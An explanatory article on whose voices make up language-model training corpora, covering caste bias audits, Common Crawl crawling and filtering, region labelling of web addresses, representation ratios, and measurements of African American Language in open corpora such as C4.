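# Whose Voices Make Up Training Corpora, and How They Shape the Values of Language Models

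## What it means to ask whose voices a corpus holds

A large language model is a program that learns to produce text from a vast collection of existing text, called its training corpus. People wrote most of that text, though some groups publish a great deal online and others very little, and machines generated the rest. Researchers try to establish who and what these corpora represent, and whether their makeup explains the opinions that models express.

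Whose voices a corpus holds matters in the case of caste in India, a hereditary social hierarchy in which the Dalits at the bottom have long faced discrimination and violence. Seth, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo write 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states. Some prompts asked only for a story, while others included the earlier stories and asked for "another" or "a different" one. They read every story, recorded the religion or caste in it, and compared the totals with census data. Culturally dominant groups appeared far more often than their share of the population would predict, and asking for a different story helped only slightly and inconsistently.

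A smaller audit of newer models, the Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026), covered Grok, Gemini and Claude. Asked to name the most intelligent engineer in an office, all three gave surnames that Indians associate with dominant castes, most often "Sharma". Asked to polish an email from "a Dalit researcher", Gemini deleted the word "Dalit". Claude kept the word in one professional biography and dropped it from another, while Grok mostly left it in. The audit gives examples but no rates, so it doesn't show how common these results are. It also attributes the pattern to the training corpus without having examined one. This explanation may well be right, but it needs separate evidence.

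### How text reaches a model

Before text can enter a corpus, somebody has to write it and put it online. Raza (2025), in *Silent erasure of Dalit voices, this time by AI!*, lists poor digitisation among the reasons Dalit literature is marginalised, and a book that nobody has scanned cannot reach the later stages of building a corpus. Languages are also unevenly represented online. According to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026), English accounts for nearly half of the world's web addresses, while languages of poorer countries, including some with hundreds of millions of speakers, have few relative to their number of speakers. The writers are not always individuals, either. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, collected 10.3 million English-language websites that have a page about their creator, and their classifier attributed three-quarters of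 them to organisations.

Next, a crawler, a program that visits web addresses and saves the pages, collects part of what is there. The usual starting point is Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has archived the web since 2008. Common Crawl cites a Mozilla Foundation study which found that at least 64% of 47 language models from 2019 to 2023 had trained on filtered versions of Common Crawl's data. Its July 2026 crawl holds 2.14 billion pages, which is still only a selection of the web. The crawler gives priority to sites close to the core of the web's network of links, so a village newsletter that nobody links to is unlikely to be collected. It also obeys robots.txt, the file in which a site's owner can tell crawlers to stay away. Common Crawl's director, Skrenta (2026), writes in *Q2 2026 Update* that the archive should be "representative of the open web". Even an archive that fully met that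 aim would be a poor sample of humanity, because the open web is itself a poor sample.

Raw crawls are full of menus, spam and placeholder text, so developers filter them heavily. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) describes the filtering of C4, a corpus that Google built from a single Common Crawl snapshot of April 2019. The filters cut lines that did not end in punctuation. They also removed pages with fewer than five sentences, pages that a language detector rated less than 99% likely to be English, and pages containing any word on a blocklist of supposedly offensive terms. Of 1.1 billion English pages in the snapshot, 365 million remained. Many later corpora also went through a quality filter that scores each page by how closely it resembles some admired source, often Wikipedia. None of these rules mentions a social group, but tests have shown that they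 remove some groups' pages at higher rates than others'.

Developers then weight the sources by deciding how much of the training text each one supplies. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, Dodge and colleagues give the mix as 60% filtered Common Crawl, 22% from a second web collection called WebText2, 8% from each of two book collections and 3% from English Wikipedia. Common Crawl puts its own share at more than 80%. The higher figure fits the pool of text that OpenAI had gathered, and the lower one fits the mix it trained on. OpenAI thus gave the general web less weight than its share of the pool and smaller collections more, which increased the influence of the people who wrote those collections. Duplicates have a similar effect, though nobody intends it, because each copy of a text counts separately. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that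 in some mixed corpora more than half of the documents have at least one duplicate.

The next stage is pretraining, which produces a base model. The model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in the corpus, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters after each batch to reduce its errors. Pretraining removes no documents, but a rare pattern has few chances to affect the parameters, and a model that favours likely continuations may hardly ever produce it.

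Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference optimisation, it learns from judgements about which of two answers is better. The examples and judgements come from a new and much smaller set of people, or from other models standing in for them. A group can be represented in the corpus but not among these people.

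### A group that shrinks

An invented example shows how modest losses add up. Suppose a country has one million adults, 100,000 of whom belong to a minority. Of the majority adults, 20% publish one web page each, compared with 12% of the minority adults. The crawler collects 50% of the majority's pages but only 40% of the minority's, because fewer links point to them. The filters then keep 40% of the majority's collected pages and 25% of the minority's.

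| Stage | Minority | Majority | Minority share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 100,000 | 900,000 | 10% |
| Pages written | 12,000 | 180,000 | 6.3% |
| Pages crawled | 4,800 | 90,000 | 5.1% |
| Pages left after filtering | 1,200 | 36,000 | 3.2% |

Finally, the developers take 60% of their training text from these pages and 40% from books and reference works, of which minority authors wrote 1%. The minority's share of the finished corpus is 0.6 × 3.2% + 0.4 × 1%, or about 2.3%.

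In odds, the minority starts at 1 to 9. Each step multiplies those odds by the ratio of the minority's rate to the majority's: 12/20 for writing, 40/50 for crawling and 25/40 for filtering. Together these ratios multiply to 0.3, which lowers the odds to 1 to 30. No single step looks extreme, and fixing one would not restore the minority's original 10% share. A perfectly even-handed filter, for example, would raise its final share only from about 3.2% to about 5.1%.

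How underrepresented the minority looks at 2.3% also depends on the reference population, the group with which the corpus is compared. The minority has less than a quarter of its proportional share when the reference population is all adults, but more than a third when it is people who publish online. Both comparisons are correct, but they place responsibility differently because the second leaves out whatever kept minority adults from publishing online.

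The example unrealistically assumes that somebody knows which pages the minority wrote. That information is mostly missing for real web text, and much of the research consists of finding substitutes for it.

### Four things called "voice"

Those substitutes measure different things, and the word "voice" covers all of them. It can mean who wrote a text, whom the text mentions, which variety of a language it uses, or which position it takes.

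A newspaper column might argue for closing a minority's schools, name the minority twenty times, and quote one of its members for a single sentence. The columnist belongs to the majority and writes standard newspaper English. A program that counts mentions would record a strong minority presence. But no member of the minority wrote the column, the minority's language variety appears in the quoted sentence at most, and the column's position is hostile to the minority. A corpus could contain a thousand such columns, and therefore a lot of text about the minority, without giving the minority a voice.

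In real corpora, too, the language of a text may not show who wrote it. Roughly 60,000 people speak Greenlandic, but when Wikimedia's language committee decided in September 2025 to shut the Greenlandic Wikipedia, its statement, *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, counted only one or two Greenlandic contributors in two decades. Most articles were short or unintelligible, and machine translation had often filled them with nonsense. A corpus that included the site would have contained Greenlandic text written by hardly any Greenlanders. The problem also occurs in English. Google's patent archive supplies more text to C4 than any other website, and Dodge and colleagues found that up to about a tenth of its patents may be machine translations from other languages.

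A mention of a group also carries the tone of whoever wrote it. Dodge and colleagues counted the emotionally loaded words in C4 paragraphs that mention either "Jewish" or "Arab", and found that 73.2% were positive around "Jewish" and 65.7% around "Arab". The gap was smaller in the corpus's New York Times articles and absent in its Al Jazeera articles. These figures describe how people write about Jews and Arabs, not how much Jewish or Arab authors contributed.

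Even careful researchers can slip from one sense of "voice" to another. Dodge and colleagues measure dialect because they consider guessing authors' identities infeasible and ethically doubtful. Yet in their discussion they describe the excluded dialect documents as "associated with Black and Hispanic authors". Many probably are, but the dialect measure misses the many Black and Hispanic authors who write standard English. The same caution applies to *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026), which audits six pretraining corpora for a tilt towards American English, since an Indian novelist who adopts American spelling adds to that tilt.

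So a finding about "representation" means little unless we know which of the four the researchers counted. Which one matters most also depends on the outcome. Researchers worried that a model handles a dialect badly would naturally count the amount of text in that dialect. A model's opinions seem to come more directly from the positions that documents take, whoever wrote them.

### What "values" means here

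Researchers record something narrower than the word "values" suggests. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) defines a question as value-laden if answering it takes a judgement about what is right or desirable, a definition that suits most of this research. "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" is value-laden, while "What is the current immigration rate?" is not. The stance of an answer is its position on the topic: support, neutral or oppose. An answer of "yes, stop it" therefore opposes immigration, even though it agrees with the question.

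A model's value on a topic *T* is the average stance of its answers. For each question *x* on the topic, the researchers generate several answers *y*, and a second model estimates the probability *p*(*s* | *x*, *y*, *T*) that the answer takes each stance *s* (support, neutral or oppose). Averaging these probabilities over all questions and answers gives three numbers that sum to one. On immigration, 0.5 support, 0.4 neutral and 0.1 oppose would count as a value that leans in favour.

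Psychologists use "value" in a stronger sense, to mean a lasting priority that guides what a person does across many situations. Three averaged numbers are weak evidence of such a priority. A model could average 0.5 support and 0.5 oppose by firmly and consistently taking the supporting side on half the questions and the opposing side on the rest, or by answering at random every time.

The stances models express also depend on how researchers ask. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) reviews earlier work in which the apparent consistency of models' values depended strongly on the method of questioning, and in which models' stated preferences differed from those their choices revealed. *Mind the Gap* (2026) links the size of that difference to the questioning procedure. *STONIC* (2026) compared the values that models endorsed one at a time with the choices they made when two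 values conflicted. Endorsement predicted choice in only 10 of 35 model configurations.

Stances still matter, because a chatbot's answer about immigration can affect the person who reads it, whether or not the answer reflects a settled disposition. But an experiment in which new training text changes a model's stances shows only that the model's answers to a certain kind of question changed, and doesn't establish whether anything deeper did.

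### The two questions

How well can anyone know the makeup of a corpus, and how far does that makeup explain what a model says? The caste stories are a good reason not to assume that answering the first question also answers the second.

Seth and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 Turbo exaggerates the dominance of majority groups beyond what its training data probably contain, in a "winner-take-all" fashion. OpenAI has not published that corpus, so the conclusion depends on an assumption about its contents. Suppose that a dominant group makes up 60% of a state's people and 95% of the characters in the model's stories. The stories alone can't show whether the imbalance came from the corpus. If the group also accounts for 95% of the relevant training text, the model is reproducing the imbalance in its data, and a more varied corpus should help. If the group accounts for 70%, the exaggeration comes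 from training or from the way the model generates text, and adding documents may achieve little.

Knowing the corpus would not settle the matter either. Dodge and colleagues had access to all of C4, and they tested a question-answering model derived from one that Google had pretrained on C4. The model tended to link "Jewish" with good qualities and "Arab" with bad ones, matching the tone they had measured in the corpus. They still wrote that they had not shown a causal link. Showing one requires changing the training text and checking whether the model's answers change too.

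## Evidence from web addresses and publishers

Web crawlers record the address of every page they save, although the page often doesn't name its author. Several open corpora keep the address next to the text, so an auditor can sort billions of documents by where they were published without reading them. Some researchers also show the address to the model during training.

### Reading an address

The most obvious clue to a site's country is the ending of its name, or top-level domain. Most countries have their own, such as .de for Germany or .ke for Kenya, while .com, .org and .net belong to no particular country. A company may also put a country code at the front of the host name (the full name of the site) or in the path after it, as in a "/uk/" section for British customers. Some addresses carry a locale tag, which pairs a language with a country, such as "ja-JP" for Japanese as used in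 Japan.

Country domains alone give a badly distorted picture of where web pages come from. In Common Crawl's statistics for 2026, European domains account for 29.70% of pages, Asian ones for 8.89%, South American ones for 2.97%, North American ones for 1.59% and African ones for 0.61%. By this measure, South America publishes nearly twice as much as North America, probably because most US sites use .com. Common Crawl doesn't assign .com and .net pages, which make up another 44.95% of the total, to any region.

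The figures also change for reasons that have little to do with who is writing. European domains fell from 22.76% of pages in 2012 to 5.97% in 2013, and were back at 21.49% by 2017. The .uk domain dropped from 1.75% to 0.77% between 2022 and 2023, then rose to 2.09%. The number of British websites surely didn't halve and recover that quickly, so the crawl or the counting must have changed. Top-level domains help to reveal sudden changes like these, but they are a much poorer guide to how countries compare, although Common Crawl (2024) describes them as "a significant indicator for the representativeness of the data".

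Another approach is to look up the location of a page's server. Dodge and colleagues did this for 175,000 addresses from C4 and placed 51.3% of the pages in the United States. Of the four countries with the next-largest English-speaking populations, India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States, the Philippines 0.1%, Pakistan 0.06% and Nigeria 0.03%. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) did the same for 100,000 addresses from each of five corpora and also found most of the pages on American servers. Both papers warn that many sites use servers abroad. A Lagos newspaper hosted in a Virginia data centre counts as American, so an unknown part of Nigeria's near absence reflects the location of data centres.

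Auditors can learn more from an address when they know who owns the site. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), for instance, identifies state media pages from a list of outlets' web addresses. The self-descriptions that Lucy and colleagues collected can also help locate a site's owner. In a manual check of 200 such pages, their software had chosen the right country for 79.46% of the sites to which it had assigned one. But this method works only for sites that describe themselves.

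### A region for one document in four

*FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026) combined most of these clues to study FineWeb, which is in English, and FineWeb-2, which covers other languages. The company Hugging Face filtered both open corpora from Common Crawl, and together they hold 30.9 billion documents.

The team first built a lookup table from a sample of Common Crawl records spanning 2008 to 2026. Each record counted as a weighted vote for a country. A country domain that matched the language settings declared by both the page and its server counted for 3 votes, a country domain with no such settings counted for 2, and a path such as "/uk/" on its own counted for 1.5. The team then pooled the votes for each site and for sections of sites. They rated a row high confidence if the winning country had at least 20 weighted votes and 90% of the total, from three or more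 crawls. The minimums were 7 votes, 75% and two crawls for medium confidence, and 3 votes and 70% for low confidence. The finished table has 1,335,000 rows.

A program then ran every document's address through a fixed sequence of checks and stopped at the first match:

1. an explicit country or locale setting in the address;
2. the lookup table, trying the section of the site, then the host name, then the registered domain;
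3. a country code elsewhere in the address;
4. the country domain, except for endings such as .tv, .io and .ai, which many sites use for reasons unrelated to the country.

Without analyzing the text, the program found a region for 7.9 billion documents, or 25.61% of the total. Only 7.71% of all documents received a high-confidence label, 3.59% a medium one, and 3.71% a low one. Another 10.6% got a label only from the last two checks, which the team treats as weak.

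The unlabelled three-quarters are disproportionately English, because English pages are far less likely than others to have an address that identifies a country. An earlier version of the dataset contained all of FineWeb-2 but only a small sample of the English corpus, and the program labelled 55% of it. The full release added 25.4 billion English documents, of which the program labelled only 4.9 billion (19%). The largest group in the finished dataset is British English, with 1.33 billion documents, ahead of American English. British sites are easier to recognise because so many of them use .uk, so this ranking probably doesn't mean that Britain publishes more than the United States.

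### How far to trust the labels

Nobody knows the true region of billions of web pages, so Al Ghussin and colleagues checked the labels against two other signals. They sampled 1,000 addresses at each confidence level, looked up where each server was located, and fetched each page again to read the locale declared in its code. The percentages below exclude pages for which a signal was missing.

| Confidence in label | Label matches declared locale | Label matches server location | All three differ | All three agree |
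|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 41.4% | 21.9% | 14.4% | 9.1% |
| Medium | 16.1% | 19.8% | 19.0% | 3.6% |
| Low | 9.6% | 17.1% | 22.6% | 3.8% |
| Weak clues only | 17.1% | 37.8% | 33.2% | 9.3% |

Even high-confidence labels matched the server's location for barely a fifth of pages, but a mismatch doesn't necessarily mean the label is wrong. A label that places a Kenyan newspaper in Kenya is right even if the newspaper's server is in Virginia. The lowest-confidence labels matched server location most often, probably because they are based mainly on country domains, whose owners tend to host their sites in the same country.

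The 41.4% match with the declared locale is more troubling, since one would expect a site's declared locale to match the country it addresses. Some of the mismatches must come from software that fills in the locale by default. But the test is also a little generous, because Al Ghussin and colleagues used the page's language tag as part of the evidence for their lookup table. Some agreement was therefore built in, although they call the two signals independent. Agreement with the declared locale falls steadily from high to low confidence, so the confidence levels are informative, but they don't amount to an error rate.

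The team therefore takes a region label to mean only that evidence from the address supports some association between the page and the region. The label does not show where the author or audience is located, or what culture they belong to. The team gives the example of an Egyptian recipe in Arabic, on a .com site, delivered by a French hosting network. Depending on the definition, that page belongs to Egypt, France or no country. The team advises against using weak labels for claims about people, identity or the representation of communities.

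Despite these problems, the gaps between regions are clear, with more than a hundred times as much text from the best-supplied regions as from the worst-supplied. Random mislabelling can't easily produce such a gap, since it would mostly move documents from large regions into small ones and make the distribution look more even. Missing labels are a bigger worry, because a Jamaican newspaper on a .com address may not count for the Caribbean at all. The differences between single languages are larger still. Chichewa, the most widely spoken language of Malawi, has 546 documents labelled as Malawian.

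Data from small regions, like the Greenlandic Wikipedia, can include text that no writer of the language produced. For 34% of the language-and-region pairs that Al Ghussin and colleagues studied in detail, more than half of the documents came from one domain. In 83 pairs, every document came from a single domain, typically a multilingual portal or a site of machine-translated filler. The dataset has 66.5 million English documents from the Caribbean but only 3.6 million in the region's other main languages. An auditor who counted documents only by region would miss that French and Spanish speakers there hardly appear.

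### Who publishes the datasets

Web addresses show where text was published, but developers also train on ready-made datasets, and an auditor can ask who assembled those. In *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2025) manually traced nearly 4,000 public datasets from 1990 to 2024. They recorded each dataset's languages and the country where the organisation that released it is headquartered. The 3,717 text datasets are of the kind used in post-training, so they cover a later and smaller stage of training than web crawls do.

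The number of languages rose to more than 600, and the number of countries to 67. To see whether the distribution had also become more even, Longpre and colleagues computed a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when every country contributes the same amount, to 1, when a single country contributes everything. For the countries behind text datasets, it was 0.92. Organisations in North America and Europe accounted for 93% of the text, and those in Africa and South America together for less than 0.2%. Geographic concentration had not changed significantly since 2013, and neither had most measures of language, although the spread of language families in text had improved. Contributions from established countries and languages had grown at least as fast as those from new ones.

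The location of an organization's headquarters is a crude measure of who wrote the text in its datasets. If a Californian university pays Nigerians to write Yoruba sentences, the dataset counts as American. The measure does capture who decides what goes into a dataset, which also matters, but it can't show that Africans wrote less than 0.2% of the text. These datasets also contain a growing amount of machine-generated text, which rose from less than 0.1% of the amount from web encyclopedias in 2020 to 10% by 2024. Much of it came from OpenAI's models.

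### Counting languages

Language is easier to measure than country because the evidence is in the text itself. Common Crawl runs an automatic detector on every HTML page and counts the page under its main language. Its language shares therefore measure pages rather than words, and the detector can identify only 160 languages.

Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an automatically generated report that reproduces Common Crawl's figures, lists 122 of the languages that the language detector recognizes as each accounting for less than 0.1% of pages in the August 2026 crawl. Gujarati, with about 65.5 million native speakers, accounts for 0.0127% of pages. Amharic, with about 35 million, accounts for 0.0046%, or about 92,000 pages in a crawl of two billion. The shares for Kashmiri and Swati round to zero. The figure of 1.7 billion speakers is a rougher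 estimate, because the report has sourced speaker numbers for only seven of the 122 languages.

Estimates of the share of English on the web depend heavily on the method. W3Techs (2026), a company that surveys web technology, finds English on 49.7% of all websites. *MECILDI V1 FIRST RUN ON TRANCO SERIES* (2026), from OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, estimates that English accounts for 22% of pages on the million most visited sites, after allowing for sites that publish in several languages. Neither figure describes Common Crawl, but the choice between counting sites and counting pages also affects any statement about a corpus.

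Common Crawl is trying to widen its coverage. Vaughan, one of its engineers, reports that 67 volunteers have contributed over 4,700 starting addresses in languages other than English. Each address can lead the crawler to many more pages, but the number of addresses is small compared with the billions of pages in the crawl.

### The representation ratio

A share means little until one compares it with something. Amharic's 0.0046% looks tiny because 35 million people are about 0.4% of humanity. The usual way to make the comparison is the representation ratio:

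*representation ratio = share of the corpus ÷ share of the reference population*

A ratio of 1 means a group's share of the text equals its share of the reference population. A ratio of 0.5 means it has half its proportional share, and a ratio of 2 means it has double. The ratio for Amharic is about 0.01.

*Mapping Languages and Demographics with Georeferenced Corpora* (Dunn and Adams, 2020) gives figures from which the ratio can be calculated for whole regions. It uses country domains to assign locations to 16.65 billion words from Common Crawl's archives of 2014 to 2017. South Asia had 23.3% of the world's people and 2.7% of the words, a ratio of 0.12. The ratio is 0.26 for Sub-Saharan Africa, 2.6 for Western Europe and 11.4 for Eastern Europe. North America's ratio of 0.29 is misleadingly low because the method discards every .com page.

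Dunn and Adams themselves subtracted the shares instead of dividing them, and the choice affects which countries stand out. India has the larger imbalance by subtraction, with 17.3 percentage points too little text, compared with 2.9 points too much for Estonia. Division makes Estonia stand out instead, because its 1.3 million people have more than a hundred times their proportional share. Subtraction gives more weight to large populations, while division shows how far the average member of a group is from parity.

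In the earlier example of the shrinking minority, the choice of reference population changed only the size of the shortfall, but it can also change whether a group counts as underrepresented or overrepresented. For example, an imaginary country of 240 million people might supply 1.2% of the pages in an English-language corpus. Ninety million of its people use the internet and 12 million speak English.

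| Reference population | Country's share | Representation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| World population (8 billion) | 3.0% | 0.4 |
| Internet users (6 billion) | 1.5% | 0.8 |
| English speakers (1.5 billion) | 0.8% | 1.5 |

Depending on the baseline, the same corpus badly underrepresents, slightly underrepresents or overrepresents the country. The ratio of 1.5 might reassure a developer who wants a fair sample of the world's English speakers, but the other 228 million people may have written almost none of the text. English speakers in such a country could well be richer and more urban than their neighbours, and a high ratio would then reflect how much a small elite writes.

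*Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) distinguishes between a test set's source users, who supply the content, and its target users, whom the results are supposed to serve. This distinction helps in choosing a reference population. If a company offers its model to the whole country, the whole population is the natural reference. If the question is whether a crawler passes over some people's pages, internet users are a better reference, though many of them read and never publish.

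Adjusting a country's population for internet access makes it a slightly better predictor of how much text the country contributes to the web corpus. Across countries, Dunn and Adams found a correlation of 0.39 between population and number of words. It rose to 0.49 when they adjusted for internet access, which still leaves about three-quarters of the variation unexplained. Adjusting for income per person lowered it to 0.28.

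Because only some documents are labelled, a high ratio is also more reliable than a low one. The 1.33 billion documents labelled as British English make up 4.3% of the corpus that Al Ghussin and colleagues labelled, and the United Kingdom has about 0.8% of the world's people. If those labels are right, Britain's ratio is at least 5, even if none of the unlabelled documents are British. A low ratio always depends on a guess about the 74% of documents without a region, because any number of them could come from the country in question.

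### What an address leaves out

A web address identifies at best a publisher, which is usually not an individual. It does not reveal a writer's gender, age or class. A newspaper publishes columns by young and old writers under the same domain, and a forum's domain may host posts by millions of people.

The methods described so far also cannot detect opinions. All of them would group together two columnists on the same site who take opposite sides on immigration. Al Ghussin and colleagues tried to capture some content by sorting groups of documents into 14 cultural categories, including values and norms. Two people who checked a sample of 100 topics could not settle on a category for 15 of them. On the other 85, the final automatic label matched theirs in only 22.4% of cases. The categories also record only what a text is about, not the position it takes.

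In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) judged web addresses too noisy for sets of captioned images and had a language model read place names in the captions instead. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0% of the English-captioned samples they could place, and a country's share closely tracked the size of its economy, with a rank correlation of 0.82. But a caption records where a picture was taken, not who published it, so a British tourist's photograph of a house in Nairobi counts for Kenya.

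All of these methods also need a corpus that is open to inspection, and the companies behind the leading chatbots don't publish the addresses they trained on. Common Crawl's statistics describe a likely source of training data, but not what the companies filtered out, how they weighted the rest, or which books and private archives they bought. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that proprietary datasets may fill some of the gaps they found in public ones. Proprietary datasets may equally widen those gaps, and outsiders can't check which is true.

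## Evidence from dialect and authors' names

Texts from the same website share an address but can still contain clues about who wrote them. Some writers use an English dialect associated with a particular community, and some sign their names. Auditors have used both clues to estimate whose writing makes up whole corpora. The estimates are least reliable for groups that supply very little of the text, which are often the groups auditors care about most.

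### A dialect classifier built from tweets

Most of this research concerns African American Language (AAL), a variety of English with its own grammatical rules. "He be driving", for example, means that he drives regularly. Many but not all African Americans speak AAL, and so do some people who are not African American.

In *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) used location in place of the human-labelled examples that classifiers usually learn from. They collected tweets that people in the United States had sent in 2013 with coordinates attached, and matched each tweet to its census block group, an area of typically 600 to 3,000 residents. The census gives the percentages of each block group's residents who are non-Hispanic white, non-Hispanic Black, Hispanic and Asian. The team averaged these percentages over all of a user's tweets to get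 four numbers that roughly describe the places the user tweets from. They dropped retweets, tweets with links and users with 1,000 or more followers, which left 59.2 million tweets from 2.8 million users.

Their model has four word lists, one for each census category, and each list gives a probability to every word in the vocabulary. The model treats each word of a tweet as coming from one of the lists. To estimate which, a program goes through all the tweets 300 times and reassigns every word. The chance that it assigns a word to list *k* is proportional to

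*(how common the word is in list k) × (n + 10π)*

where *n* is the number of other words in the tweet that currently belong to list *k*, and *π* is category *k*'s share of the user's census numbers. The neighbourhood therefore counts for as much as ten additional words, while the average tweet has about nine. A tweet from a mostly Black neighbourhood starts out leaning towards the African American list, but it can end up elsewhere if its words are more common in the other lists.

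The trained model gives any new text four proportions that sum to one. For new tweets, Blodgett and colleagues started with equal weights for the four categories, so that only the words affected the result. The same approach suits web pages, which have no coordinates. An auditor can label a page with the variety that has the largest proportion or, more strictly, require a proportion above 0.8, as *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017) does for tweets.

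The model detected AAL. The spelling "iont", for "I don't", was 931 times as likely under the African American list as under the others. Of 31 spellings that earlier studies had linked to AAL pronunciation, all but "brotha" were also more likely under that list. Habitual "be", as in "he be driving", was about 12 times as common in tweets by users with a very high African American proportion as in those by their white-aligned counterparts.

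But the classifier ignores grammar, including word order, so it counts the "be" in "he be driving" the same as the "be" in "to be driving". The "Asian" list, one of the four, also failed. It filled up with foreign words, and its proportions had a correlation of only 0.29 with the census figures, compared with 0.83 to 0.87 for the other three. Even where the lists work, they describe language, not people. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) calls such tweets "black-aligned" because people of any race may have written them.

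### How little AAL the corpora hold

Dodge and colleagues ran this classifier over C4 in 2021. It labelled 97.8% of the documents White-aligned English, 0.07% African American English, 0.09% Hispanic-aligned English and the rest "other". They also ran it over a version of C4 without the blocklist and found that the blocklist had removed 42% of the documents labelled African American English and 32% of those labelled Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of the White-aligned documents and 7.2% of those labelled "other".

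The blocklist's makers intended it to keep rude words out of a search engine's automatic suggestions, where a false alarm does little harm. In C4, each false alarm removed a whole document. Dodge and colleagues sorted a sample of 100,000 removed documents into 50 clusters and found that only 16 of them, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Other clusters covered medicine, law and politics. In a small sample they read by hand, 22% of the removed documents mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were non-offensive or non-sexual. The list also contains a slur that some Black speakers have reclaimed, and a word filter can't take account of who is using the word.

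The blocklist explains only a small part of why C4 has so little AAL. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) repeated the count and found 447,032 AAL documents without the blocklist and 280,604 with it, a loss of 37%. Even without the blocklist, AAL made up only 0.11% of the documents.

Some AAL may have been removed earlier, when C4's makers discarded pages that a language detector did not classify as English with high confidence. Blodgett and colleagues tested a different detector, langid.py, on their tweets. It classified 13.2% of the African American-aligned tweets as non-English, compared with 7.6% of the white-aligned ones. Nearly all the rejected tweets the team checked were in English.

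A bigger reason is probably that AAL has mostly been spoken rather than written, while the articles and company pages that fill a web crawl are mostly in standard English, which the classifier labels White-aligned. So the 97.8% mainly measures how standard the English in C4 is, not how much of it white people wrote.

Deas and colleagues extended the count to 12 open corpora, labelling a document African American Language (AAL) if AAL made up a larger proportion of it than any other category. They used samples for the four largest corpora.

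| Corpus | Documents labelled AAL |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 (sample) | 0.18% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| RefinedWeb | 0.12% |
| C4 without the blocklist | 0.11% |
| The Pile | 0.08% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| OpenWebText | 0.03% |
| Dolmino mix | 0.03% |
| FineWeb (sample) | 0.03% |
| OLMo mix (sample) | 0.02% |
| DCLM-Baseline (sample) | 0.01% |
| RedPajama, first version | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

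FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only pages that a classifier rates as educational, has the least AAL. RedPajama-v2, which its makers left largely unfiltered, has the most. This suggests that filtering affects how much AAL a corpus contains, though the corpora also draw on different sources. The RedPajama-v2 figure is the least reliable in the table. It has a margin of error of 0.09 percentage points, and dividing the number of flagged documents by the sample size gives 0.39% instead.

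Deas and colleagues say African American Language (AAL) is underrepresented compared with US demographics. That must be right, since millions of people speak it, but nobody can calculate a representation ratio because the US census doesn't ask about dialect, and the most relevant baseline, AAL's share of all public writing, is unknown.

### Authentic text and caricature

Deas and colleagues also checked how many of the labelled documents contained AAL at all. Three AAL speakers with a background in linguistics judged, among other things, whether each of 1,054 texts from C4 had identifiable features of AAL. They confirmed fewer documents where the classifier was more confident, the opposite of what one would expect.

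| AAL proportion from the classifier | Documents in C4 | Readers found AAL in |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| Above 0.9 | 120 | 23.0% |

Weighted by the number of documents in each band, the confirmation rate is about 42%. Many of the rejected documents were lists of search terms and musicians' names, such as Lil Wayne. A classifier that only counts words would score such a list very highly, because few ordinary connecting words dilute the names and slang. That may be why the confirmation rate falls towards the highest bands. The original tweets contained a hint of this problem. AAL constructions became more common as the African American proportion rose to between 0.7 and 0.8, then less common above that.

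The classifier labelled 280,604 documents in C4 as AAL, but the check covered only the about 60,000 with a proportion of at least 0.5. Most of the labelled documents scored lower, and nobody read them. The readers also saw no documents outside the labelled set, so the study can't show how much AAL the classifier missed.

The blocklist's removal rates apply to the same mixture of AAL and rappers' names, but the blocklist evidently removed some real AAL too. Deas and colleagues used a second classifier that detects 17 grammatical constructions, and all of them were rarer in the version of C4 filtered with the blocklist. Omission of a form of "to be", as in "he running", was the most common construction without the blocklist and far less prominent with it. The constructions people use vary with region and class, so filtering may affect some AAL speakers more than others.

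Even a document that does contain AAL may misrepresent it. The readers thought that 51% of such documents in C4 were unlikely to be the work of a native speaker. They judged 70% of these to be machine-written. The others included corporate social media posts that borrowed AAL-like slang and forum posts that exaggerated it. Some of these judgments may be wrong, since readers in an earlier study by some of the same researchers judged 21% of human-written AAL texts to be unnatural or probably not human. But 51% is well above that, so much of the suspicion was probably justified. Together, the two checks imply that only about a fifth of the documents with a proportion of at least 0.5 read like AAL by an AAL speaker (42% × 49%).

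Song lyrics are a different problem, because many of their writers are native speakers. Deas and colleagues searched for runs of eight tokens (words or pieces of words) that also occurred in a large collection of hip hop lyrics, and found such runs in about 12% of the AAL documents in C4. They regard their estimates as lower bounds because the search misses altered spellings, but some matches must also be coincidences. Rap lyrics are authentic enough, but they are far from typical of everyday AAL.

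The readers judged that 24.5% of the AAL texts in C4 reinforced stereotypes and that 28.9% were inappropriate for a model to generate. These two figures deserve less weight than the others because the readers agreed less on these judgments. Cohen's kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.62 for whether a native speaker had written the text, but 0.19 for appropriateness and −0.02 for stereotypes. There were only about 14 shared texts on which to compare the readers. Deas and colleagues deliberately left the terms loosely defined to capture personal views, and three different readers could easily have produced different percentages.

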